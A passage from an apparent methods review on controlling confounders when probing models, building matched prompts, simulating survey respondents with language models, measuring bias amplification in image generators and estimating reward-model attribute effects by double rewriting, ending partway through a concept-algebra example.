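Probes need another kind of control because they are trained. A flexible probe can learn a task by itself, even if the model under study doesn't represent the property in any useful way. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task that has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task but random answers. Their real task was to name the part of speech of each word, using 45 tags. In the control task, every distinct word received a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared, so the probe could succeed only by memorising. They define

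selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it could memorise many more of the random tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed accuracy on the real tags.

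Control tasks can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer simply makes it easier to recognise each word.

One weakness of the method is that the control score depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe, because the probe has to identify a word from those activations to recall its random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. The paper's own probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

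A more serious limitation is that high selectivity can't rule out a confounder that always occurs with the target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. With a random label for each prompt, Devbunova's first probe should score about 50% on new prompts. Its selectivity on the original contrast would then be nearly 50 points, even though it had learned to recognise benchmark format. Random labels are unrelated to both the target and the confounder, so comparing against them can't show which of the two the probe learned.

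A better control task keeps the confounder and randomises the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from one run of a language model into another will let the model solve a task. Position is a confounder here because success is more common for activations from early in the model's written reasoning. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes for the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they must have picked up more than position. The equivalent for Rembrandt would be to shuffle the labels "Rembrandt" and "not Rembrandt" among pictures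 that show dress of the same period.

Another option is to measure how well the text alone distinguishes the two sets. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) requires that someone who sees only the texts should do no better than chance at guessing which set each came from. The paper is about whether a benchmark leaked into a model's training data, but the rule suits any control set. Assigning items to the two sets at random satisfies it exactly. When items are not assigned at random, Braun combines a random-label control with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the texts.

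A dataset that several studies of test awareness have used to score their probes fails this requirement. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on only the words in the dataset's 400 prompts, and it separated tests from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.993. Length alone gave 0.595. Noël also rebuilt a published concept direction after randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference, which removes the direction's meaning. In eight comparisons, these randomized directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. A score is therefore weak evidence for a concept direction unless it clearly exceeds the scores of randomized directions.

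Subtracting a control adds noise. In Braun's study, one result had a p-value of 0.0075 when the analysis treated the correction for surface differences as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in the correction raised the p-value to 0.0745.

### Templates and natural text

A researcher can write control prompts from a template, such as "a painting of a [subject] by [artist]", or collect captions or passages that people wrote. A template keeps the rest of the wording constant, but the result applies only to that wording, and few studies justify the wording they chose. Natural text covers the variety of real use but does not control the confounders. For example, captions that mention Rembrandt often also mention portraits, museums and the seventeenth century.

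In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the circuit, or set of connections, that a language model uses to make a verb agree with its subject. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for different sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Someone who used templates from only one group would have described that group's circuit as the model's way of handling agreement, and more examples from the same templates would not have corrected the mistake.

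The same thing can happen with the wording around a concept. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then paired each test wording with each ordinary one, keeping the task text identical. Each of the 36 pairs gave a direction for "being tested" and a score for how well that direction separated other prompts. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. A researcher who used only one pair could have concluded either that larger models are more aware of tests or that they are less aware of them.

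Noël expresses the reliability of such a comparison between models as

σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_mw²/k + σ_mi²/n + σ_r²/(kn))

for k wordings and n batches of test items. Here σ_m² is the variance due to real differences between models, σ_mw² the variance because models respond differently to different wordings, σ_mi² the same for items, and σ_r² the remainder. In these data σ_mw² was 13.4 times as large as σ_mi², so adding items hardly helps and adding wordings does. Reaching the conventional reliability of 0.80 would take about nine wordings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. The estimate rests on only four models, and the differences that Noël actually measured between them were so small that no number of wordings would have been enough. A second model family gave a similar requirement of ten. The studies that Noël reanalysed used one.

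Nobody seems to have made the corresponding estimate for painters' names in image models, but the set that Kolli and colleagues built for occupations includes the kinds of prompts it would need. Each occupation has five base prompts, two paraphrases of each, and three versions with a substituted place or activity, for 18 prompts per occupation and 1,656 in all. A researcher can use the paraphrases to estimate how much the wording matters and the substitutions to estimate how much a particular setting matters.

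In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) use an approach between templates and natural text. They extracted 30,000 short passages from old books. For each one, GPT-4o wrote two new passages with a similar structure, one with a concept such as ambition and one without. A prompted classifier then relabelled the new passages, and the researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels. The sentence structures therefore vary as they do in books, but each appears equally often with and without the concept.

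This prevents a probe from relying on structure, but the words can still differ. In one published pair, Jake says he is aiming for a million followers this year, while Sarah wants her followers to see something. The pair differs in ambition, but also in the speaker's sex and the mention of a number. These extra differences don't matter if they cancel out over thousands of pairs. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained control probes on random labels and on scrambled input, which test whether the probe is learning by itself. A words-only classifier like Noël's would test more directly whether the concept can be predicted from the vocabulary alone.

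### Calibrated concept profiles

Wilam (2026) goes further in *Calibrated concept profiles* and generates the surroundings of a concept from stated probabilities. The method measures how strongly each neuron, a single unit in a network's layers, responds to a concept. Wilam tested it on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code, using 188 elements of the Python programming language as concepts, such as the "for" loop, which repeats a set of steps.

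Wilam first listed the things that vary around a loop, such as variable names, nesting, length and neighbouring instructions, and counted how often their values occur in 253,398 public Python files. A program then generates prompts by drawing each value at its observed rate, and records every draw. It makes three sets:

- **Set A** contains the target in its normal role, such as a working "for" loop.
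- **Set B** contains the same word in other roles, such as in a comment, a piece of quoted text or a variable name. Its neighbouring instructions are supposed to match those in set A.
- **Set C** contains ordinary code with no particular target.

For most concepts, the same word appears in both sets A and B, so subtracting the average activation for B from the average for A removes what the word contributes regardless of its role. This is the "Rembrandt Street" control on a large scale. Each set has 720 prompts, built by placing eight basic versions of the target in 90 surroundings each.

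Neurons differ in how much their activations normally vary, so a raw difference of 0.5 may be large for one and trivial for another. Set C supplies the unit. An activation x becomes

z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on set C at the same kind of position. Wilam distinguishes 20 kinds, according to the type of token and how far into the prompt it stands. The profile of a concept is the average z in set A minus the average z in set B, for every neuron. If a neuron averages 1.9 on A and 0.9 on B, and its σ₀ is 0.5, its entry in the profile is 2 (invented numbers).

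To find the noise floor, Wilam draws sets A and B twice and computes a profile from each draw. The distance between the two profiles is

d = √(2(1 − cos))

where cos is their cosine similarity. A cosine of 0.986, the median over all concepts, gives a distance of about 0.17. This distance becomes the unit for comparing profiles, so a change of 3 units is three times what new surroundings alone would cause.

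Wilam runs nine checks before using the profiles. Two of them use shuffled labels or split sets, and if either fails, the method should not be used on that model. The other seven limit the conclusions a researcher may draw.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the two draws agree? | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| How many prompts are needed? | A median of 56 out of 720 for a cosine of 0.99 with the full set |
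| Does prompt length matter? | For eight types of statement, it affects more than 5% of neurons (55% in the worst case) |
| Does a different mix of surroundings matter? | It moves the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Are the uncertainty intervals wide enough? | Yes at the median, but too narrow for 33 of 188 concepts |
| Do sets A and B have the same neighbouring instructions? | No: the largest gap per concept was 19 to 68 percentage points, against a planned limit of 15 |
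| Does a profile remain after shuffling the A and B labels? | Passed: real profiles were at least 7.2 times as large as the shuffled ones' 95th percentile |
| Do two halves of the same set give a profile? | Passed: real profiles were at least 6.0 times as large as the 95th percentile |
| Does the lower limit on σ₀ matter? | Hardly: it moves the profile by at most 0.035 noise units |

The program was designed to make set B differ from set A only in the target's role, but it failed to match their neighbouring instructions, which left a confounder in place. Wilam found it by counting the neighbouring instructions in the text of the finished prompts. The check covered the eight concepts that can contain other instructions, and all eight missed the limit. For two of them, Wilam could reweight set B to match set A, which moved the profile by 2.95 noise units for "for" and 5.50 for "with".

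The noise floor is also too low for some purposes. Both draws use the same eight basic versions of each concept, so the difference between them reflects the change in surroundings but not the effect of choosing different versions. Wilam therefore calculates uncertainty intervals by resampling the eight versions. In an image study, two sets of prompts with different subjects but the same three phrasings of "in the style of Rembrandt" would have the same problem.

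Only 4 of the 188 profiles stayed within one noise unit when Wilam changed the mix of surroundings. This sensitivity is less of a defect, because the right answer depends on the mix, just as the effect of a style depends on whether few or many of the pictures have hats. Stating the probabilities at least lets readers know which answer they are getting. Wilam did not test how well the public Python files represent the code that the model trained on.

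Within these limits, the profiles seem to capture something real about the model. Wilam switched off the 5% of neurons with the largest entries for each concept. For 14 of the 16 concepts tested, this increased the model's prediction error at the end of the main training by more than switching off the same number of random neurons did. The neurons also do not simply detect a word. Python uses "for" both in loops and in a compact expression for building lists, but the two uses shared only about a quarter of their top neurons, compared with 5% expected by chance and 87% between two draws of the loop's own profile.

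All of this comes from one model and one programming language, where a program can determine exactly what role a word plays. An image version would need a list of the things that vary in captions, such as subject, setting, medium and dress, with a rate for each. Set B would probably be the hardest part, because it would have to combine Rembrandt's name, in roles that don't invoke his style, with the same subjects and settings as set A. A role such as a street name, as in "Rembrandt Street", fits only a limited number of them.

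## When matched prompts are still unequal

Matched prompts that differ by a single word can still vary more than the target concept, because a reader or a model fills in whatever the words leave out. Social scientists ran into this problem well before current image models existed. In a survey experiment, people read a short invented scenario in which the researcher varies one detail at random to see how their answers change.

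### Details that readers fill in

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, discuss a scenario that describes a country as either "a democracy" or "not a democracy". People who read "a democracy" also tend to imagine a richer country that is mostly white and Christian and allied with the United States. If they are less willing to attack it, any of these beliefs could be the reason.

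Let Z be the wording a respondent reads, and B_i(Z) what respondent i then believes about the rest of the scenario. The two versions are information equivalent if

B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) for every respondent i

The counterpart of information equivalence for image prompts is that each concept except the target must be equally likely under both prompts. Assigning the versions at random doesn't guarantee information equivalence, because it balances the groups of readers but not what they imagine.

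Dafoe and colleagues expect respondents to reason roughly like someone who knows which attributes go together in the real world. If respondents do, the democracies they imagine should differ from the dictatorships they imagine in the ways that real ones do, which makes the unwanted differences predictable. For an image model, the differences should instead follow which attributes go together in its training pictures and captions.

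Dafoe and colleagues tested this on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support an attack. Respondents also answered questions about ten background features, such as the country's wealth and religion, as they were ten years earlier, so that they wouldn't treat these features as results of the present political system. If the two groups answered these questions differently, the wording had changed more than it should have. The researchers call this a placebo test, and they used it to compare several ways of writing the scenario.

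| Scenario | Result of the placebo tests |
|---|---|
| Only the political system varies | All ten features differed, in the predicted direction |
| Adds that the situation is general and not about a specific country | Similar differences |
| Also states the country's alliances, trade and military strength | Smaller differences on these and closely related features, large ones on wealth, religion, race, region and oil |
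| An assassination attempt decides the political system | Much smaller differences on most features |

In the last version, a gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president dies and the army takes over, or the president survives and the country stays a democracy. Because chance decides which happens, respondents can infer little from it about the country's wealth or religion. Dafoe and colleagues call this an embedded natural experiment.

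It worked less well in a childcare study in which a lottery decided whether an employee got a free place. Some differences remained, possibly because losers imagined a lottery with few places and winners imagined one with many. The result also applies only to situations that fit the story. Respondents thought the assassination scenario was much more typical of the Middle East and North Africa than of Western Europe.

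The main finding held in every version despite the imbalance. Respondents were less willing to attack a democracy, and the effect was slightly larger in the assassination version. A failed placebo test therefore shows that an estimate could be biased, but not how large the bias is.

A painter's name is more like another of their examples, in which a welfare applicant has a name such as Emily or Latoya. Adding an assessment of the applicant's work reduced the differences in what respondents assumed about her, but their assumptions about whether she grew up poor and whether she would soon have another child still differed depending on her name. The assassination method has no obvious equivalent here, because it is hard to invent a chance event that determines someone's race.

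### A simulated supermarket

Researchers now also run such experiments with language models as the respondents. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2025, first released in 2023), Gui and Toubia had GPT-4o-mini play a grocery shopper. They used 40 products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price, and asked 50 times for each combination whether the shopper would buy. For comparison, they asked the same question of a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans, who saw every product at a random price.

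People bought less as the price rose, but the simulated customers bought most at moderate prices, so their demand curve was an upside-down U. It kept this shape when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

To find out what else had changed, the researchers asked the model to fill in other details of the scene. When the product's current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing brand, and a later expiry date. These associations are reasonable in real shops, where a high price often indicates an expensive shop or a better product. But an experiment on price needs to keep the customer and the shop the same, and here the implied shop changed along with the price.

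Gui and Toubia explain the problem as an ambiguous prompt. "The product is currently priced at $5" could introduce either of two questions:

- What does a customer do when the price happens to be $5? This is P(purchase | price).
- What does a customer do when someone sets the price to $5 and leaves everything else alone? This is P(purchase | do(price)), where "do" marks an intervention.

The two readings have different answers, so a model that answers one correctly must answer the other incorrectly. Gui and Toubia conclude that better models will not remove the problem. That seems a little too strong, because a future model could learn to assume the second reading, the one an experimenter wants, by default. Current models learn mostly from text about the world as it is, which favours the first reading.

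Part of the odd curve may have a simpler cause. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) repeats the simulation with GPT-4o and finds from the model's written reasoning that it often treated a price of zero as a mistake and declined to buy. When added context led it to treat the product as free, demand fell as the price rose, as it does for people. This explains the left end of the curve, but not why the shape remained in the original study after the zero price was removed.

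The same ambiguity affects a prompt with a painter's name. The researcher wants to know how a scene would look if someone changed its style to Rembrandt's. But a model trained on captioned pictures has mostly learned what Rembrandt's pictures look like, including things that often appear in them, such as hats.

### The cost of adding details

Stating the details that would otherwise vary can reduce the problem without eliminating it. Gui and Toubia gave the model 500 invented customers per product, each with an age, income, occupation and other details. The demand curve improved but was still wrong.

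In the Coca-Cola example, they then also fixed the price of a competing drink at $8.26, Coca-Cola's own regular price. The simulated customers now bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than $8.26 and never if it cost more. Real shoppers are less consistent, since many don't check the other brand's price. Stating the competitor's price removed it as a confounder but gave it far more influence than it has in a shop.

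This trade-off doesn't arise in the same way with human data, because an analyst can adjust for a competitor's price after the data is collected, without mentioning the price to the people studied. In a simulation, the adjustment has to go into the prompt, where it can change the behaviour under study.

Gui and Toubia measured the trade-off with a panel of real people who had answered the same price questions and many others. They added facts about each person to the prompt in twelve stages and compared the simulated purchase rates with the panel's.

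| Facts in the prompt | Average error in the purchase rate |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic facts | 0.225 |
| plus how easily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| plus patience about money (two measures) | 0.099 |
| plus aversion to risk | 0.141 |
| plus seven more measures, up to environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
| plus five personality traits | 0.193 |

Adding one relevant fact to the prompt more than halved the error, but most of the facts added later undid that gain. Gui and Toubia suggest that the model gave too much weight to whatever the prompt mentioned. However, they added the facts in only one order, so the later increase in error could come from particular facts, such as risk aversion, as well as from the number of facts.

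Newer models have the same problem. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, simulated people who answered an opinion survey after a leading statement, or who talked to an assistant that praised or criticised a book or film. Afterwards they asked about facts that neither treatment could change in a real person, such as race and citizenship. They measured the difference between the two conditions as

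TVD = ½ · Σ |P(z | condition 1) − P(z | condition 0)|

where the sum runs over the possible answers z. If 55% of the simulated people are US citizens in one condition and 40% in the other, and the rest are not, the TVD is 0.15 (invented numbers). Small samples push this measure above zero even when nothing has changed, so it needs a noise floor too.

Most models showed substantial differences, which means the treatment had changed who the simulated person was. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status increased the differences for several models, while adding the person's answers to questions about the specific topic reduced them. The additions had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B in the conversations about books and films. The practical advice is to add details relevant to the treatment and outcome, a few at a time, and to repeat the placebo test after each addition.

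Some confounders are easier to handle by crossing them with the target than by fixing them at one value. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that simulated Chinese subjects in Chinese and American subjects in English, which confounded culture with language. Simulating both nationalities in both languages would have separated the two effects.

### Telling the model about the experiment

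Gui and Toubia describe the experiment in the prompt, a remedy they call unblinding. In their new prompt, they explained that a customer was taking a survey, that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer saw only one price. If the model uses this information, it has no reason to infer from a high price that the shop is expensive. The method resembles the lottery in the childcare study, except that the prompt describes the researcher's actual randomisation instead of a fictional one.

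Unblinding reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60% for every GPT model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. They also trained GPT-4o-mini on the human survey answers for some types of product and tested it on other types, with and without the description of the experiment. In a further version, the training data included non-experimental records of people's ordinary Amazon purchases.

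| Extra training for GPT-4o-mini | Error without the description | Error with the description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, not described as an experiment | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, described as an experiment | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon records, not described | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon records, described | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Without extra training, an error of 0.397 is still very large, since always guessing a purchase rate of 50% could never be off by more than 0.5. Training on human answers helped much more than unblinding did. The description was most useful when the training data mixed an experiment with ordinary shopping, because it could then show which kind applied.

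The comparison is also confounded. The ordinary prompt told the model to be a customer, whereas the unblinded one told it to be an expert in predicting customers. The unblinded prompt also stated the range of prices, which gives a rough idea of what the product normally costs. Some of the improvement may come from these differences rather than from the mention of randomisation. Testing each role with and without the description would show how much.

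### Could this work for pictures?

Placebo tests are easy to adapt from surveys to image models. Counting off-target changes in pictures from matched prompts is already a placebo test. It is simpler than the survey version because the model's assumptions are visible in the pictures, so there is no need to ask anyone what they imagined, as a survey researcher must.

Specifying details can also be used here, with the same drawback. Writing "bareheaded" in both prompts may remove many of the hats, but it probably also makes the head more prominent, perhaps through a closer view or more elaborate hair. Judging by the similarity scores from Su and colleagues, longer prompts may also weaken the painter's style.

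Unblinding is harder to transfer to image models. A text encoder such as CLIP treats every phrase as a description of the picture, so a sentence about random assignment might just add dice or lettering. Captions rarely describe experiments, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn what such a sentence implies.

A system that uses a language model to expand or plan the prompt is more promising. The researcher could tell the language model that the style varies at random while the scene stays fixed, and ask for two prompts with the same clothes, setting and light. This would equalise the details that the language model writes, but the image model would still receive the painter's name and everything it has learned to associate with that name would still apply.

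Asking a system to restyle a finished picture is closer to a real intervention, because the scene exists before the style is applied. The edit can still add more than brushwork, as with the Van Gogh edits that resembled *The Starry Night*.

### Training captions that don't resemble the prompt

Unequal wording can also distort a comparison between a model and its training data. Suppose hats appear in 80% of the pictures a model generates from a prompt containing a painter's name, but in only 60% of the training pictures whose captions include the name. Before concluding that the model exaggerates the association, the researcher has to check that the captions and the prompt are otherwise alike, and they usually are not.

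Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, worked through this problem for gender and occupation. They generated pictures for 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four prompts and 500 pictures per prompt and occupation. They then sampled 500 training pictures per occupation from captions that named it, and used CLIP to classify the gender of the people in both sets. For each occupation, the amplification is

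A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. A positive value means that the generated pictures are further from an even split.

For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, which gives A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, but Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations that leaned towards men in one set and towards women in the other.

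On average, 59.5% of the training captions contained explicit information about gender, while the prompts contained none. People also seem to mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job, just as they tend to leave out "yellow" when describing a yellow banana. Among training pictures of mechanics, the caption gave the gender for 68% of the women but only 30% of the men. A prompt for "a mechanic" therefore resembles the captions that leave gender out, which mostly accompany pictures of men.

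Among the training pictures of engineers, women made up 40% of those whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. Women also made up 10% of the engineers the model generated, so the model amplified the gender imbalance compared with the pictures whose captions mentioned gender, but not compared with the rest.

Removing captions with gender words lowered the average to 8.66 points. The remaining captions differed from the prompts in other ways. Many described clothes or activities, and some used the occupation word in another sense. The training captions for "president" included presidents of companies and clubs, while the generated pictures mostly showed heads of state.

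To deal with this, Seshadri and colleagues used a language model to turn captions and prompts into vectors, then chose the 500 captions per occupation most similar to the prompt. This alone lowered the average to 6.76 points, and also removing gender words lowered it to 4.35.

| Training captions used | All four prompts | "A photo of the face of …" | "A portrait photo of …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
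| Those without gender words | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Most similar, without gender words | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

Differences in wording thus account for about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The result depends heavily on the prompt, since half of the amplification remained for "a portrait photo". That remainder could be real amplification or a mismatch that the two corrections missed. The correction by similarity could also introduce error, because the language model that chose the captions may associate some occupations with one gender.

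Seshadri and colleagues also removed the mismatch by using the training captions themselves as prompts, which reduced the amplification to 0.68 points. Much of this drop was inevitable, because captions that state a gender almost always produced a person of that gender. The amplification for captions without gender words, 2.05 points, is more informative.

Users still get an unfair picture of engineers. Someone who types "an engineer" gets women 10% of the time, although 25% of the model's training pictures of engineers show women. But the explanation changes, because the model seems to have learned fairly accurately what people leave out of captions, and a short prompt produces the kind of picture whose caption leaves those details out.

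The same mismatch may affect the earlier comparison of gender shares in training data and generated pictures. Girrbach and colleagues used every caption that contained the category's name, so some of the unexplained variation could come from captions unlike the prompts. For a painter, the equivalent correction would be to leave out captions that mention hats before comparing how often hats appear, and to prefer captions as plain as the prompt.

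Other studies don't use the training captions. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) treats the training data's baseline for "lawyer" as too hard to estimate, and examines how the gender share changes with the sampling settings. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares the images with US workforce statistics. Averaged over occupations, the share of women in images from its four Stable Diffusion models was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce, with the smallest gap for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. This comparison measures how far the images are from reality, but it can't separate what the model added from what was already in its training data.

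### Rewrites that change too much

Researchers increasingly have a language model write their matched prompts because it can make edits too complicated for word swaps. Any edit changes the wording as well as the attribute, so Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, describe even a one-word change as a compound treatment. The language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and in 14.1% when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence.

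Yang and colleagues correct for this with a noise floor made from paraphrases that change about as many tokens as the edit does. With this correction, only 5 of 120 tests on an earlier medical benchmark remained significant. Equal rates of change don't prove that gender has no effect, because paraphrases might push answers in both directions while the gender swap pushes them all in one. They therefore also test for a consistent direction, and found one when a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

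A noise floor doesn't correct an estimate when the rewriting model makes the same unwanted change every time. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a correction for this case.

Reward models score a language model's answers and stand in for human preferences during training. Suppose we want to test whether a reward model gives higher scores to positive sentiment. We could ask GPT-4o to make a negative text positive and change nothing else, then compare the scores. But GPT-4o also tends to correct spelling mistakes. If the reward model penalises spelling mistakes, the positive version will score higher even if sentiment has no effect.

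Reber and colleagues let GPT-4o rewrite the text a second time, back to its original sentiment, and compare the two rewrites with each other. Both have correct spelling, so the effect of the correction cancels. Write R(y) for the score of text y, and Re(y, w) for the text after a rewrite that sets the attribute to w (1 if present, 0 if absent). The effect for one text is

- if it has the attribute: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
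- if it lacks the attribute: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

and the estimate is the average over all texts.

One example uses an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The original review began with "It", was full of spelling mistakes, and scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great" and scored −5.6. The second began with "It" again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero.

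### When the errors cancel

The method gives the right answer on average if the unwanted changes follow the same distribution whichever way the rewrite goes, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient and don't claim that they always hold.

The first condition also implies that a second rewrite leaves the same traces as the first. If every rewrite shortened a text by a tenth, the second version would be shorter than the first, and this difference would not cancel for a single text. It would cancel in the overall average if half of the texts had the attribute, because the two formulas subtract in opposite orders.

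The second condition fails if, for example, spelling mistakes are penalized more in a positive review than in a negative one. The estimate then applies to texts as GPT-4o writes them, which may not be the texts the researcher cares about.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on data in which they controlled the correlations. They added spelling mistakes only to film reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more mistakes, the simple comparison of averages and the single rewrite both gave increasingly wrong estimates, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. This case favours the double rewrite because GPT-4o corrects nearly all spelling mistakes when rewriting in either direction.

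A harder test used a sentiment classifier, whose output should hardly depend on length. Reber and colleagues made the long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The simple comparison then showed a large effect of length. The single-rewrite estimate was close to zero but drifted as the correlation between length and sentiment grew, while the double-rewrite estimate did not drift.

On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. One of the models was a revision designed to reduce an earlier model's preference for long answers. According to the double-rewrite estimates, the revision reduced this preference less than it had seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity. The true effects in these models are unknown, so the evidence that the double-rewrite estimates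 are better comes from the controlled tests.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a feature explains a reward model's choice by rewriting the lower-scoring answer to add the feature and the higher-scoring answer to remove it. For one reward model, 45.6% of GPT-4o's explanations passed when the rewriter added the feature, but only 35.6% passed in both directions. Testing both directions partly protects against a rewriter that improves every text it rewrites, because the improvement would make the removal test fail.

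*VoirDire* (2026) bounds the error that faulty rewrites cause in a related task, using pairs of rewrites to find the directions in a model's internal space that respond to an irrelevant attribute. The error is at most 2ρ/λ, where ρ is the size of the disturbance from faulty rewrites and λ is the strength of the intended signal. A few faulty rewrites therefore do little harm if the attribute has a strong effect, but they can obscure a weak one.

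### Attributes with no opposite

Double rewriting needs an attribute that a text can gain and lose, but some texts have no sentiment to reverse. In one example from Reber and colleagues, an assistant asks whether someone wants to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. After two rewrites, it asks whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading the rewrites, and avoid datasets where the attribute is not well defined.

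In one case from the same dataset, an answer that called bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup had the label "negative". The first rewrite called the soup wonderful and barely changed the score, from 0.100 to 0.102. The second rewrite had to produce a negative version, so it called the soup disappointing, and the score fell to 0.051. The double rewrite therefore measures a drop of about 0.05 for a change from praise to complaint, which has little to do with the original answer.

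One could apply the same method to image prompts by asking a language model to add Rembrandt's style to a caption and then remove it. If the model tidies the grammar or adds "highly detailed" in both directions, those changes cancel. But it may add details associated with Rembrandt, such as "by candlelight", only when it adds his style, and remove them when it removes the style. These details then depend on the direction of the rewrite, which violates the first condition, so their effect stays in the estimate.

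The instruction to remove the style is also incomplete. A picture without Rembrandt's style still has some style, and the rewriting model could substitute a photograph, a cartoon or a painting by Frans Hals. Each substitute gives a different comparison, so the researcher has to name the replacement style in the instruction.

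## Subtracting and projecting in the model's noise predictions

Rewriting a caption can't separate Rembrandt's style from hats if the image model still receives his name. Concept algebra, an editing method from Wang and colleagues, keeps the name but uses only part of its effect. At each denoising step, it takes the style-related part of the noise prediction from a prompt that includes the style, and the rest from a prompt that doesn't.

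### Scores

The method relies on a quantity called the score. If y is the noisy picture at some step and x is the prompt, the score is

s[x](y) = ∇_y log p(y | x)

This is the direction in which a small change to the picture would most increase its probability under the prompt. A diffusion model already supplies it, because the noise that a well-trained network predicts is the score times a constant:

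ε(y, x) = −σ · s[x](y)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise at that step.

Scores are useful here because of the logarithm. Suppose that style determines some features of a picture and the other concepts determine different ones. The probability of the picture is then a product of separate factors, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

s[x] = s_Z + s_W + s_0

Here s_Z depends only on the prompt's style, s_W only on its other concepts, and s_0 on neither. Two prompts that differ only in style have the same s_W and s_0, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the difference in s_Z.

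### Replacing only the style

To change the style of "a portrait of a mathematician", the method goes through these steps:

1. Write prompts x_0 to x_k that vary the style and hold everything else fixed, such as "a portrait of a mathematician in Art Deco style" and "a portrait of a mathematician in Impressionist style".
2. Predict the noise in the current picture under each prompt, and subtract the prediction for x_0 from the others.
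3. Find the subspace that these differences span, meaning everything one can reach by adding multiples of them, and the matrix P that projects onto it.
4. Predict the noise under the original prompt and under a prompt with the wanted style, and combine the two:

   ε_edit = (I − P)·ε(y, x_orig) + P·ε(y, x_new)

5. Apply guidance, remove some of the noise, and return to step 2.

The matrix I − P keeps whatever lies outside the style subspace. The subspace must be recomputed at every step because the same style requires different changes to different noisy pictures. The differences also contain small irregularities, so Wang and colleagues keep only as many of the strongest directions as they need to explain a chosen share of the variation.

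A concept with L values needs at most L − 1 dimensions, so the prompts "a man" and "a woman" are enough for sex. Style has far more values, but it may consist of smaller attributes such as colour, stroke and texture. If three attributes had five values each and affected separate features, they would produce 125 styles but need at most 3 × 4 = 12 dimensions. The differences between 13 prompts could span these.

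Wang and colleagues used a list of 28 styles from ChatGPT, so their method needs about 30 network evaluations per denoising step, compared with two for ordinary guidance. They acknowledge that it requires a lot of computation.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose a picture consists of only two numbers, one for brushwork and one for hats, and the scores at some step are as follows (all invented):

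- the empty prompt: (1, 1)
- "a mathematician": (1, 2)
- "a mathematician in Art Deco style": (2, 2)
- "a mathematician in Impressionist style": (4, 2)
- "a mathematician in Rembrandt's style": (5, 6)

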